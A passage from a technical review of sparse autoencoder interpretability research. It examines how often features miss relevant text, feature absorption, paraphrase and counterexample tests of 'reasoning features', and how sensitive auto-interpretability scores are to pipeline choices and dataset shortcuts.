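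Early targets also make the results of the copying check look slightly better than they should. If only three tokens come before the target, a matching run that ends at the target has at most four tokens, so it can't count as an overlap of five or more. If this applied to a fifth of the generated texts, the 3.1% overlap with activating examples would be 3.9% among the texts where a long match was possible, slightly above the 3.7% for pairs of real examples.

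Researchers could probably fix this easily by instructing the generator not to start with the target, as Huang and colleagues did in their prompt. Texts that open with the target may also differ in other ways, so researchers could measure how much of the higher failure rate is due to position. They would cut real activating examples down to five tokens before the firing token, then two, then none, and record how often each feature still fires.

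## What the 2025 study found, and why features miss relevant text

Most of the features that Tian and colleagues tested fired reliably on the generated texts, but some easily interpreted features missed nearly all of them. On average, features in wider SAEs missed the texts more often than features in narrower ones. The study doesn't establish why. One plausible cause is feature absorption, which other researchers have studied in detail using an easily checked concept, the first letter of a word.

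### Scores within one SAE

The most detailed results are for the million-feature Gemma Scope SAE with an L0 of 107, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The researchers sampled 10,000 of its features, and 2,061 passed the filters. Most of these had high sensitivity, though scores ranged from 0 to 1.

| Other measurement of the feature | Correlation with sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Auto-interpretability score | 0.24 |
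| Frequency (how often it fires) | −0.06 |
| Decoder similarity (how close its direction is to the nearest other feature's) | 0.06 |

The researchers conclude that sensitivity captures something the other measurements don't. A correlation of 0.24 means that auto-interpretability accounts for only about 6% of the variation in sensitivity, though noise in both scores lowers the correlation. When the researchers looked at features with high sensitivity and low auto-interpretability, they found that most seemed interpretable, and they attributed the mismatch to the automated score. The frequency figure excludes the rarest features, which the filters had already removed.

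The opposite disagreement, where a feature has a high interpretability score but low sensitivity, is more worrying. Of the 1,347 features with an auto-interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those had 0.2 or less. Tian and colleagues write that "many" interpretable features have poor sensitivity, though these 82 are only 6% of the group.

With only ten texts per feature, some low scores will occur by chance. Suppose that all 1,347 features had a true rate of 0.85, close to the average for SAEs of this width:

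| Sensitivity score | Features observed | Expected by chance, independent texts | Expected by chance, correlated texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 82 | 13 | 72 |
| 0.2 or less | 23 | 0.01 | 3 |

The last column again assumes a correlation of 0.1 between texts from the same query, using the beta-binomial model, which is standard for such data. A correlation this small could explain most of the 82, but not the 23. Even without the three whose target tokens may have come too early, around 20 features seem to have a serious problem.

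### Wider SAEs have lower averages

The researchers then compared 29 Gemma Scope SAEs, all trained on the same layer, with widths from about 65,000 to a million features and L0 from 20 to 200. They started with 2,500 features from each. Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for the SAEs with 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. Features in the widest SAEs therefore missed about 14% of their generated texts on average, roughly double the 7% missed in the narrowest.

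At any given width, SAEs with a higher L0 had higher average sensitivity. (The paper uses "sparsity" to mean L0, so its statement that sensitivity increases with "sparsity" means that the less sparse SAEs did better.) The effect of L0 was small by comparison, with averages differing by only about 0.02 within each of those two widths.

A second comparison used the smaller SAEs from SAEBench, which were trained on Gemma 2 2B and on Pythia-160M, a small open model. They come in seven types and have between 4,000 and 65,000 features. The researchers chose SAEs with an L0 close to 80 and tested up to 1,000 features from each. The results were noisier, but wider SAEs had lower sensitivity for all seven types.

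One of the seven was the Matryoshka SAE, whose training requires small subsets of its features to reconstruct the activation vector without the rest. Its designers wanted to stop general features from developing gaps as the SAE grows, but its sensitivity also fell with width.

### Whether the filters could produce the decline

The filters removed far more features from the wider SAEs:

| Width | Features examined per SAE | Features remaining | Share excluded |
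|---|---|---|---|
| 65,000 | 2,336 | 1,144 | 51% |
| 131,000 | 2,438 | 990 | 59% |
| 262,000 | 2,381 | 798 | 67% |
| 524,000 | 2,339 | 629 | 73% |
| 1 million | 2,278 | 485 | 79% |

The comparison therefore covers about half of the features at one end and a fifth at the other. Tian and colleagues made two checks. First, they varied the share of shortened examples on which a feature must still fire, normally 90%. Wider SAEs had lower averages at every cut-off they tried. But this check varied only one filter, and a feature still needed 15 activating examples to be included.

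Second, they reweighted the features so that every SAE had the same mix of common and rare ones. A feature in frequency band $b$ gets the weight

$$w_b = \frac{\text{average share of features in band } b \text{ across all SAEs}}{\text{share of this SAE's features in band } b}$$

If a band contains 40% of one SAE's features but an average of 30% across the SAEs, each of that SAE's features in the band counts as 0.75 of a feature. The decline with width remained after this reweighting, as did the smaller effect of L0. Reweighting can correct for differences in how the features that passed the filters are distributed across bands, but it can't account for the features that failed.

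Simple arithmetic shows how much could depend on the excluded features. Let $x$ be their average sensitivity at 65,000 and $y$ their average at a million. Taking the middle of each reported range, the averages over all features would be

$$0.49 \times 0.93 + 0.51x \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.21 \times 0.86 + 0.79y$$

If $x$ and $y$ are equal, the wider SAE has the lower average unless both are above 0.98, so the decline doesn't depend on assuming that the excluded features are especially good or bad. But it could disappear if the excluded features differ between SAEs. For example, with $x$ at 0.7 and $y$ at 0.8, both averages are 0.81. There is no particular reason to expect such a difference, but the results don't rule it out. They support a decline among fairly common features that need little context, but don't show what happens to the other four fifths of the features in a million-feature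 SAE.

The generated texts may also match the features of wider SAEs less well, and the human ratings weren't compared across widths. This could account for part of the decline, but probably not all of it. Even if unsuitable texts caused half of the misses at a million features and none at 65,000, the corrected average for the wider SAEs would be about 0.92, which only just reaches the bottom of the range for the narrower ones.

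### An appendix table that doesn't fit

The rise in average "sensitivity" from 0.83 to 0.98 after filtering, mentioned earlier, comes from an appendix table on the SAEBench SAEs. Every filtered average is between 0.978 and 0.987. On Gemma 2 2B, the filtered average is 0.984 at a width of 4,000 and 0.982 at 16,000. At 65,000 it ranges from 0.978 to 0.986, depending on the type of SAE. If these were the same scores as in the main results, the decline with width in this collection would almost disappear after filtering.

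The table also conflicts with the paper's main text on individual types. According to the main text, ordinary ReLU SAEs had the lowest sensitivity of all on Gemma 2 2B, but in the table they have the second-highest average of the seven types, both before and after filtering.

The column most likely reports instead how often features fire on their own shortened examples. The filter uses this rate, so the average among passing features must lie between 0.93 (14 of 15 examples) and 1. If three quarters of them fired on all 15 examples and the rest on 14, the average would be 0.983, the figure in the table.

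Tian and colleagues don't say this, and the table's caption calls the column sensitivity. But if this reading is correct, the table and the main figures can both be right, and the rise from 0.83 to 0.98 shows only that the filter worked, not how filtering affects sensitivity to new text.

### Checking misses against the first letter of a word

The generated-text test can show that a feature misses relevant texts, but not what went wrong inside the SAE. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *A is for Absorption*, using concepts such as whether a word starts with S, which a program can label in every case without human judgement.

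The researchers gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that list words with their first letters, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and end with a new word whose first letter the model has to supply. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the activation vectors at the new word. A linear probe is a simple classifier, and each one here finds the direction that best separates words starting with its letter from the rest. The researchers then found the SAE feature that best matched each probe and counted that feature's errors.

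None of the Gemma Scope SAEs did as well as the probes. First-letter features tended to have high specificity and low sensitivity in SAEs with a low L0, and the reverse in SAEs with a high L0. In 2025, Tian and colleagues also found higher sensitivity at higher L0, but they did not measure specificity, so some of that gain may come from features that fire too readily.

One of the features looks like a good detector of words starting with S. It is in an SAE with 16,000 features on layer 3, and its F1 score is 0.81. In a sample prompt full of S words, it fires on all of them except "short". There, a different feature that normally responds to variants of "short" fires instead.

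The "short" feature carries the missing information. Its direction is slightly aligned with the probe for S, with a cosine similarity of 0.12, about a fifth of the main S feature's. But it fires about five times as strongly on "short" as the S feature normally would, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction to the reconstruction. When the researchers switched this feature off, the model became much less confident that "short" starts with S. Switching it off had no significant effect if they had first removed the S component from its direction.

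This is called feature absorption. The SAE still encodes the fact that "short" starts with S, but in a feature that nobody would think to check. A researcher who relied on the S feature would conclude that the model didn't represent the first letter.

### Why training for sparsity rewards absorption

Suppose a model represents "starts with S" by a direction $f_1$ and "short" by a perpendicular direction $f_2$, both of length 1. A word that starts with S has the vector $f_1$, except "short", which has $f_1 + f_2$. In the obvious solution, the SAE has one feature for each direction, and both fire on "short".

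Chanin and colleagues compare this with a family of alternatives, controlled by a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1:

| | Encoder row | Decoder direction | Activation on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|
| S feature | $f_1 - \delta f_2$ | $f_1$ | $1 - \delta$ |
| "Short" feature | $f_2$ | $f_2 + \delta f_1$ | $1$ |

The reconstruction of "short" is the sum of the two decoder directions, each multiplied by its activation:

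$$(1-\delta)f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

This is correct for every value of $\delta$, so the reconstruction error can't favour one solution over another. The sparsity penalty can. If "short" has probability $p_{11}$ and other S words have probability $p_{10}$, the average total activation of the two features is

$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}$$

This total is lowest when $\delta$ is 1, where the S feature doesn't fire on "short". For instance, if 5% of tokens start with S and 0.1% are "short", full absorption lowers the total from 0.051 to 0.050. The reduction is tiny, but no part of the loss grows as $\delta$ increases.

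The proof assumes an L1 penalty and considers only this one family of solutions, but the researchers also trained small SAEs on artificial data. When four directions occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one direction could occur only together with another, the general feature stopped firing wherever the specific one did. The same happened with a variant of TopK, which has no penalty term but limits how many features can be active. Absorption lets the SAE use another feature within that limit to improve the reconstruction.

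Absorption can also be partial. When the researchers let the strength of the general direction vary, its feature often still fired alongside the specific one, but at around a fifth of its normal strength. The general feature did not fire at all only when the general direction was weaker than usual. A sensitivity test that counts any activation above zero would record most of these cases as successes.

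### How researchers detect absorption, and how often they find it

A missed word isn't necessarily a case of absorption, because the SAE may simply have lost the information. Chanin and colleagues therefore apply several conditions. They first find all the main features for a letter, since an SAE may reasonably split a concept in two. For example, one SAE has separate features for words starting with a capital L and a small l. They count an extra feature as a main one if adding it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03.

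Next, they collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of the main features fires. For each word, they estimate how much the model's answer would suffer if they switched off each of the other features. They count the word as a case of absorption if one feature matters much more than any other and its direction has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe. The absorption rate is then

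$$\frac{\text{words that meet these conditions}}{\text{words the probe correctly assigns to the letter}}$$

The researchers found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some they trained on small Qwen and Llama models. The paper charts the absorption rates but gives no overall figure. The rates varied widely between letters and were higher in SAEs that were wider or had a lower L0. The researchers think their method underestimates absorption because it ignores cases where several features share the missing information or where the main feature fires weakly.

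The method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then, the model has moved the information about the letter to a later token. Karvonen and colleagues avoid this problem in SAEBench by measuring how much of the probe's direction the other features contribute, without switching anything off. Researchers still use the first-letter task on new designs. *Tree SAE* (2026) follows the original set-up, and *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends it to families of related concepts.

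### Whether absorption explains the decline

Absorption fits both trends that Tian and colleagues found. Wider SAEs have more absorption and lower sensitivity, while SAEs with a higher L0 have less absorption and higher sensitivity. Width could matter because a wider SAE has more specific features that can fire in place of the general ones.

But Tian and colleagues did not measure absorption in the features they tested. They cite it as a special case of poor sensitivity with a clear cause. Chanin and colleagues studied Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,000 and 65,000 features, so their results overlap with the larger comparison only among its narrower SAEs. First letters may also be unusual, because every word has one, so any feature for a particular word could absorb it. A feature for watermelons covers far fewer specific cases that other features could absorb.

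The result for Matryoshka SAEs is mild evidence that absorption isn't the only cause. These SAEs are designed to prevent absorption, so if it were the whole explanation, their decline should have been noticeably weaker. The paper reports that they showed a decline, but not whether it was smaller than for other SAEs.

The weak correlation with decoder similarity is little evidence against absorption, because a feature's highest similarity to any other feature is a poor indicator of absorption. A feature that absorbs another takes on part of the other's direction, but absorbing features typically had a similarity of only 0.05 to 0.15 with the probe. Many pairs of unrelated features could easily be that similar.

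A direct test would check, for each generated text that a feature missed, whether another feature supplied its direction. Researchers could also vary the width of SAEs trained on artificial data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso already use such data to match each SAE feature with its closest true feature and calculate how many of that true feature's firings it catches.

### A related test with paraphrases

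Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the generated-text test on newer SAEs, or on transcoders, which are similar networks that predict a layer's output from its input. The closest study is *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026), by Huang, Jiang and colleagues (not the Huang and colleagues who studied neurons). It used GPT-4o to paraphrase short texts and measured how often a feature that fired on the original also fired on the paraphrase.

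They trained small TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with every combination of three widths and three values of $k$, the maximum number of features that can fire at once. The figures below are averages for what they call rare features:

| | Lowest setting | Middle setting | Highest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k$ = 32, 64, 128 | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Width = 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

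Neither row matches the 2025 results. Width made almost no difference, and allowing more features to fire lowered sensitivity instead of raising it. In a separate check on Gemma 2 9B, with $k$ fixed at 64, sensitivity fell from 0.672 at a width of 16,000 to 0.647 at 65,000. This drop is in the same direction as the 2025 result, but it is small and based on only three training runs at each width.

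They propose that features miss relevant text because they compete for places among the top $k$, so a small change in wording can push a feature below the cutoff. In the paraphrase, 94% of the firings closest to the cutoff disappeared, compared with only 0.6% of those furthest above it. This mechanism differs from absorption because the features that take over need not carry any of the missing information. It can't explain the decline in Gemma Scope, though, because JumpReLU features don't compete for places.

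The cutoff may also help explain why the two studies disagree about L0. Raising $k$ from 64 to 128 adds many weak firings just above the cutoff, and the paraphrase test counts them all. Tian and colleagues mostly used examples with strong activations, so they would rarely have tested these weak firings.

There are other reasons not to treat the paraphrase study as a refutation. Its "rare" features fire on 0.5% to 5% of activation vectors, which would make them extremely common in a million-feature SAE, where the average is about 0.01%. Its averages exclude nearly three quarters of the working features in the main GPT-2 SAE, which fire on less than 0.5% of vectors. The researchers also averaged the activation vectors over each text's tokens before applying the SAE, so a feature that responds strongly to a single word might not register.

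A paraphrase may also remove what a feature tracks. If it changes "favorite color" to "most cherished color", a feature for the word "favorite" should not fire. The researchers checked that the paraphrases kept the meaning of the text, but not that they kept each feature's property, and they acknowledge that some features may track wording. The choice of texts also had a large effect. For the same SAEs, average sensitivity was 0.585 on the 148 pairs used for most comparisons and 0.467 on a larger set of 1,712, a difference nearly as large as the whole effect of $k$.

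Some of these misses seem preventable. Huang, Jiang and colleagues added a term to the training loss that penalises an SAE when a feature from the original text falls towards the cutoff in the paraphrase. On the larger set, this raised average sensitivity from 0.467 to 0.555, with almost no change in reconstruction error. The added term made no real difference on Gemma 2 9B, where far fewer texts had features nearly tied at the cutoff.

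## Paraphrases and counterexamples written to break a feature's interpretation (Ma and others, 2026)

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a language model deliberately look for cases where features fail, whereas Huang, Jiang and colleagues paraphrased texts without trying to make any particular feature fail. Ma, Liang and colleagues tested features that fire more on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. Such a feature may track reasoning, or only words that tend to accompany it, such as "let", "so" and "wait".

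### What would count as a reasoning feature

Researchers usually find these features by running an SAE on ordinary text and on chain-of-thought text, in which a model writes out its steps before answering. They keep the features whose activations differ most between the two. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues, in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, instead looked for features that fire selectively on a vocabulary of reasoning terms. Both methods could select a feature that only detects the word "wait".

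Ma and colleagues require three things of a genuine reasoning feature:

- It fires reliably on reasoning in many domains, and much less on other text.
- It doesn't fire on other text just because that text contains phrases common in reasoning, such as "therefore".
- It stays stable when a paraphrase changes the vocabulary, tone or style but not the logic.

The third criterion concerns sensitivity, because a feature that goes silent on a faithful paraphrase has missed reasoning that is still there.

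The study has 14 main configurations. Each combines one layer of a model (Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 4B or a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1) with one set of reasoning texts, either solutions to hard maths problems or answers to general questions. For each configuration, the researchers took 1,000 reasoning excerpts of up to 64 tokens and 1,000 from the Pile, a large collection of ordinary text. They recorded each feature's highest activation in every excerpt and calculated Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two averages in standard deviations:

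$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar{a}_{\text{other}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

For each of the two sets of reasoning texts, the candidates were the 100 features with the highest $d$. In the six Gemma layers, only 11 to 32 of the 100 were the same for both sets. This is already a reason to doubt that the candidates are general reasoning features, since such features should rank highly on both maths and everyday questions.

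### Inserting a feature's favourite tokens

The first test checks whether a few words are enough to raise a feature's activation. For each candidate feature, the researchers found the tokens on which it activated most strongly, on average, in the reasoning texts. They inserted a few of these tokens into ordinary texts, usually three in 64, and compared 500 altered texts with 500 unaltered ones. They tried eight insertion methods, such as putting the tokens at the start, scattering them or adding two-token phrases, and classified each feature by the method that had the largest effect.

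| Effect of insertion | $d$ | Share of candidates, 14 main configurations | Share of candidates, Gemma 2 (4 configurations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.8 or more | 23–66% | 1–8% |
| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 6–16% | 4–18% |
| Small | 0.2 to 0.5 | 14–25% | 29–36% |
| Negligible | Below 0.2 | 10–55% | 44–57% |

Between 45% and 90% of candidates responded in each main configuration, based on the sum of the first three rows. The abstract gives this range for all 22 configurations, which also include Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 8B and two other ways of ranking features, but the figures in the appendices range from 43% to 96%.

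Some features that counted as responding did so only weakly, including most of those in Gemma 2. If activations were normally distributed, a $d$ of 0.2 would mean that an altered text had a higher activation than an unaltered one only 56% of the time, and a $d$ of 0.8 would mean 71%. The researchers compared altered texts only with unaltered ones, not with texts containing three random tokens. This matters because any odd words at the start of a text might disturb a feature, and in the configuration they examined most closely, putting the tokens at the start worked best for 70% of features.

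In that configuration, the average activation was 417 on ordinary text, 550 after insertion and 558 on reasoning text. Ma and colleagues say that insertion raises activation to the same level as real reasoning. But the medians were 26, 69 and 144 respectively, so the averages seem to depend on a few very large values.

Even a large response shows only that certain words can raise a feature's activation. The feature might also respond to reasoning that doesn't contain those words.

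### Searching for counterexamples

The second test covers features that did not respond to insertion, up to 20 from each configuration. Google's Gemini 3 Pro receives a feature's top tokens, some reasoning texts on which the feature fires strongly, and its activation at each token. The model proposes what the feature detects, then writes ten texts meant to show that the feature doesn't track reasoning.

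Five of the texts contain the proposed pattern but no reasoning. These succeed if the feature's activation exceeds half of its maximum on the reasoning texts. The other five paraphrase the feature's strongest reasoning examples, and should keep the content and reasoning but change the wording, grammar or style. These succeed if the activation stays below a twentieth of that maximum. The search stops after three successes of each kind, or after ten rounds.

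Instead of paraphrases, an earlier preprint, from January 2026, used new reasoning texts that avoided the pattern. Paraphrases make a better test, because the feature is known to fire on the original.

Feature 4010 in Gemma 3 4B is a clear example:

| Kind of text | Opening | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original reasoning | "I need to consider the number of marbles Olivia initially possesses, which is 7" | Fires strongly |
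| Written without reasoning | "First, I need to wipe the table. It is covered in crumbs from dinner." | Fires strongly |
| Paraphrase of the original | "Start by noting the 7 marbles Olivia has originally." | Does not fire |

The paraphrase then adds the two marbles Olivia finds and gets nine. Gemini concluded that the feature detects the phrase "First, I need to", and that its activation was about the same, 677, on text about complex planning and text about wiping tables.

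None of the 248 features in the main experiments passed as a genuine reasoning feature, and Gemini was highly confident about 236 of them. Another 126 searches in the appendices gave the same result. Most searches were short. Three quarters finished within two rounds, and only three features reached the limit of ten. (These figures cover 153 features, and the paper doesn't explain why the number is lower than 248.)

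### Whether the counterexamples are fair

The researchers measured whether each text made the feature fire, but they report no human check of whether the paraphrases kept the reasoning or the other texts lacked it. Gemini proposed the interpretation, wrote the texts and classified the feature. The paper prints three examples of each kind for every feature in one configuration, and some look unfair.

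Feature 491 fires on a passage that sets out to consider the ethical concerns of AI, starting with training data. One of its "paraphrases" is a single sentence saying that ethical risks are greatest during data collection. This sentence gives a conclusion without the reasoning behind it, so a genuine reasoning feature should not fire on it. The other two paraphrases are also bare statements.

The texts meant to contain no reasoning have the opposite problem, since they can include some. In one, a person assembling a bookshelf has to work out which board goes at the bottom and decides to look for the pre-drilled holes. The preprint counts "deliberative planning" as a kind of reasoning, so a genuine reasoning feature might well fire on this text.

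Other examples are convincing. Feature 444 missed a paraphrase that subtracts 27 from 100 and explains why the zeros make borrowing necessary, which is plainly reasoning. A blinded rating like the one Tian and colleagues ran would show how many of the counterexamples are valid. Until someone runs one, the figure of zero out of 248 depends partly on Gemini's judgement of what reasoning is.

A paraphrase can also be a fair test of one interpretation but not of another. The marble paraphrase is good evidence that feature 4010 doesn't track reasoning. But it drops the words "I need to", so it isn't evidence against the view that the feature detects people announcing their next step.

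### Why sparsity might favour a cue over reasoning

Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect such results. Suppose that the activation vector for a reasoning text is

$$\mathbf{h} = a\,\mathbf{v}_1 + b\,\mathbf{g}$$

Here $\mathbf{v}_1$ is the direction of a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", and $\mathbf{g}$ is the varied content of the reasoning, spread at random over $k-1$ other directions. With an L1 penalty of $\lambda$, the optimal representation of this vector shrinks every component by $\lambda/2$ and sets any component smaller than that to zero. The cue is one component of size $a$, so most of it remains. The content is split across many components with a typical size of only $b/\sqrt{k-1}$, so nearly all of them fall below the cutoff as $k$ grows.

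For example, let $a$ and $b$ both be 1 and $\lambda/2$ be 0.3. The cue keeps 70% of its length, or 49% of its squared length. The content keeps about 35% of its squared length if it is spread over four directions, but only 0.04% if it is spread over 100. A TopK SAE has the same problem, because a fixed number of active features can't cover content spread over more and more directions.

This differs from feature absorption, where a more specific feature carries the missing information. Here the SAE loses the information altogether.

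The argument assumes that the SAE already has a perfect direction for everything, that these directions are all perpendicular, and that the content has no structure. Real reasoning may have structure. If algebra used a few directions strongly and planning used a few others, most of these components would exceed the cutoff, and the SAE could have good features for each kind of reasoning. The argument also assumes that the stable direction is a superficial cue. If a model had one direction that was active whenever it reasoned, an SAE could represent it just as easily. The researchers describe the analysis as stylised and say that it isn't a complete account of how SAEs train.

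### Finding a failure and estimating a failure rate

One valid counterexample refutes the claim that a feature always tracks reasoning. But sensitivity is an average over many texts, and a text selected because the feature missed it can't help to estimate that average.

Consider a feature that fires on 90% of paraphrases, which most people would call reliable. If the search ran for all ten rounds, Gemini would write 50 paraphrases. Treating the results as independent, the chance of at least three misses is

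$$1 - \sum_{i=0}^{2} \binom{50}{i}\, 0.1^i\, 0.9^{50-i} \approx 0.89$$

Even a feature that fired on 95% of paraphrases would have a 46% chance of failing. A useful control would be to run the same search on features whose interpretation nobody disputes, such as the one for Arabic script, and count how many pass. Ma and colleagues don't report one.

The speed of the searches gives some information about rates. A feature that fired on 90% of paraphrases would have a 7% chance of missing at least three of the first ten, yet most searches ended within two rounds, so these features must miss a large share of Gemini's paraphrases. But Gemini wrote those paraphrases to remove the wording that it predicted the feature needed. If 95% of the texts in some collection of reasoning contained "First, I need to", a perfect detector of that phrase would have a sensitivity of 0.95 to reasoning in that collection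 and close to zero on the paraphrases.

The method of Tian and colleagues would probably give feature 4010 a high score as well. Both methods start from the feature's activating examples, but the generator in Tian and colleagues' method has to keep whatever the examples share, so it would write more texts containing the phrase. Gemini had to change the wording while keeping the reasoning. The two results are compatible because a feature can reliably detect a phrase and still be poor at detecting reasoning.

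In the paraphrase study by Huang, Jiang and colleagues, rare features in the main GPT-2 SAE missed about 42% of the paraphrases used for evaluation. The researchers also selected examples to read closely, 49 in which a rare feature dropped out of the top $k$ and 20 in which it stayed. They warn against treating these as a random sample, which would give a miss rate of 71%. They also point out that many of the 49 features had not been firing on the original text, since a feature can be in the top $k$ with a negative value.

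### Replies and other paraphrase tests

Nobody appears to have published a reply that repeats the counterexample search. The nearest thing to contrary evidence comes from steering, which means amplifying a feature while the model answers questions. When Ma and colleagues tried this with three features, accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%, a much larger effect than the "minimal changes" in their abstract. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports a gain of 7 percentage points from features chosen because they promote the keywords of particular reasoning strategies.

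Neither result settles what the features track. Ma and colleagues cite earlier work in which forcing a model to write "wait" and keep reasoning, instead of stopping, raised its accuracy on competition maths. A feature that only made the model write "wait" might therefore raise accuracy too.

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also uses rewrites aimed at single features, but it reports averages instead of selected successes. Gemini rewrote hundreds of documents for each feature:

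| Feature's description | Documents | Average change in the target feature | Average change in other active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory phrases or clauses | 523 | 9% | 26% |
| Punctuation such as full stops and apostrophes | 519 | 1% | 22% |
| Opening quotation marks before speech or statements | 422 | 16% | 5% |
| Full stops at the ends of sentences | 407 | 35% | 11% |

A change of 100% would mean complete removal. For the first two features, the rewrites affected the other active features more than they affected the target. Punctuation may be unusually hard to remove, but the results show how different a search can look when you count the failed attempts too.

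The kind of change matters too. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares the set $A_0$ of features that fire on a prompt with the set $A_v$ that fire after a change to it, and calculates the share that go silent:

$$\frac{|A_0 \setminus A_v|}{|A_0|}$$

Changing a prompt's context or the text wrapped around it altered the set of active features more than small local edits did. A miss rate measured on paraphrases therefore applies only to similar rewrites.

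Some researchers rely on features staying stable under paraphrase. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) uses the cosine similarity between two texts' SAE activations to measure whether a paraphrase keeps the original's meaning. That score couldn't replace a human check of Gemini's paraphrases, because a feature that failed to fire on a faithful paraphrase would make the paraphrase look unfaithful.

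## How much scores depend on the models, prompts and samples used

A sensitivity score depends on the language model that wrote the test texts, the wording of its prompt, and the activating examples in that prompt. Tian and colleagues did not publish scores from a second generator, a second prompt or a second draw of examples. Three audits from 2026 measured how much choices like these affect other SAE scores. None of them tested the 2025 sensitivity score, so their results apply to it only by analogy.

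### Which choices change an auto-interpretability score

In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested which choices affect scores most. They aimed to score about 250 features per experiment in each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They repeated the scoring while changing one part of the procedure at a time: the corpus, the random draw of activating examples, the model that writes the description (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini), or the wording of the finished description. The scoring methods were simulation, detection, fuzzing and "purity", which measures whether a feature's strongest activations fall on text that fits its description. Gemini Flash did all the judging.

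For each choice, they calculated an intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between features}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between features}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within a feature}}}$$

An ICC of 1 means that every feature keeps its score when the choice changes. An ICC near 0 means that knowing a feature's score in one run says almost nothing about its score in the next. The researchers call anything below 0.5 poor. Each cell below gives the value for Pythia, then Apertus:

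| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Model writing the description | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Scores depend most on which examples are sampled and which corpus is used. Rewording a description makes little difference, except in fuzzing. Some of the variation between corpora may be legitimate, because a feature for program code should behave differently on Wikipedia and on GitHub. But scores also differed between the Pile and C4, which are both collections of general text.

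Feature rankings mostly changed with a new draw or corpus. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as two random lists of ten would, or less. Two such lists, picked from 250 features, would share 0.4 features on average. These changes were not visible in average scores, and the mean detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across the four corpora.

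Pipeline choices together accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of SAE did. On Pythia, the draw of examples accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores, and the type of SAE for less than 7%. The comparison is a little uneven, because it sets four pipeline choices against one architectural choice with only three options. A low ICC can also arise when features are truly alike, since small errors then make up most of the variation. Even with these caveats, the rankings are unreliable, which matters to anyone who uses the scores to pick out individual features.

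### Scoring well without reading the description

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that simple rules can score well on some test sets without using the feature's description. A high auto-interpretability score on such a test set is therefore not enough to show that the description helped the judge predict the feature.

The main test set came from Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing runs for 500 random GPT-2 features. In fuzzing, the judge answers a question about marked tokens. Neuronpedia cut each activating passage to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so the ninth token was nearly always marked. In the non-activating passages, a program placed the marks, and they rarely fell on the ninth token. A rule that answers "yes" only when the ninth token is marked would therefore usually be right, even though it ignores the text.

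Chen scored this rule by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of activating passages it accepts and the share of non-activating passages it rejects. Guessing would score 0.5. The rule scored 0.979, while the language models that had judged the same passages scored 0.838. A rule that only counted the marks scored 0.969, because non-activating passages averaged 3.6 marks and activating ones averaged 1.9.

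Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the program's code and had to infer which version had run. If the program had placed the marks at random within non-activating passages, the ninth-token rule would score 0.880, and its lead over the language models would no longer be statistically clear. The counting rule doesn't depend on where the marks are.

Chen also tested how much the score depends on the feature descriptions. A small model trained to predict firings from a passage and a description reached a correlation of 0.526 on new features. The same kind of model trained without any descriptions reached 0.438, or 83% of that score. When Chen instead gave the first model a blank description, it reached only 12% of its full score, but it had never seen a blank description in training and may have failed because the input was unfamiliar.

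These results show that the test data contain a shortcut, but they don't show that the judges used it. Three language models each judged 11 activating passages whose ninth token was unmarked, and each accepted 9 or 10. In another test, Chen used a commercial model called Jev to score 49 features on the Neuronpedia passages and on ordinary text cut at random points. The average score was 0.478 on the Neuronpedia passages and 0.331 on the ordinary text, but the two rankings of features had a correlation of 0.73, and a preregistered test did not show that the shortcut had reordered them. The two sets of passages also differed in length and composition, so the shortcut may not explain the whole difference in scores.

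Chen recommends reporting the best score a rule can get without the description, and checking that a judge does badly when given the wrong feature's description. Jev passed the second check easily, as its score fell from 0.331 to 0.013.

### Reruns, known answers and differences between SAEs

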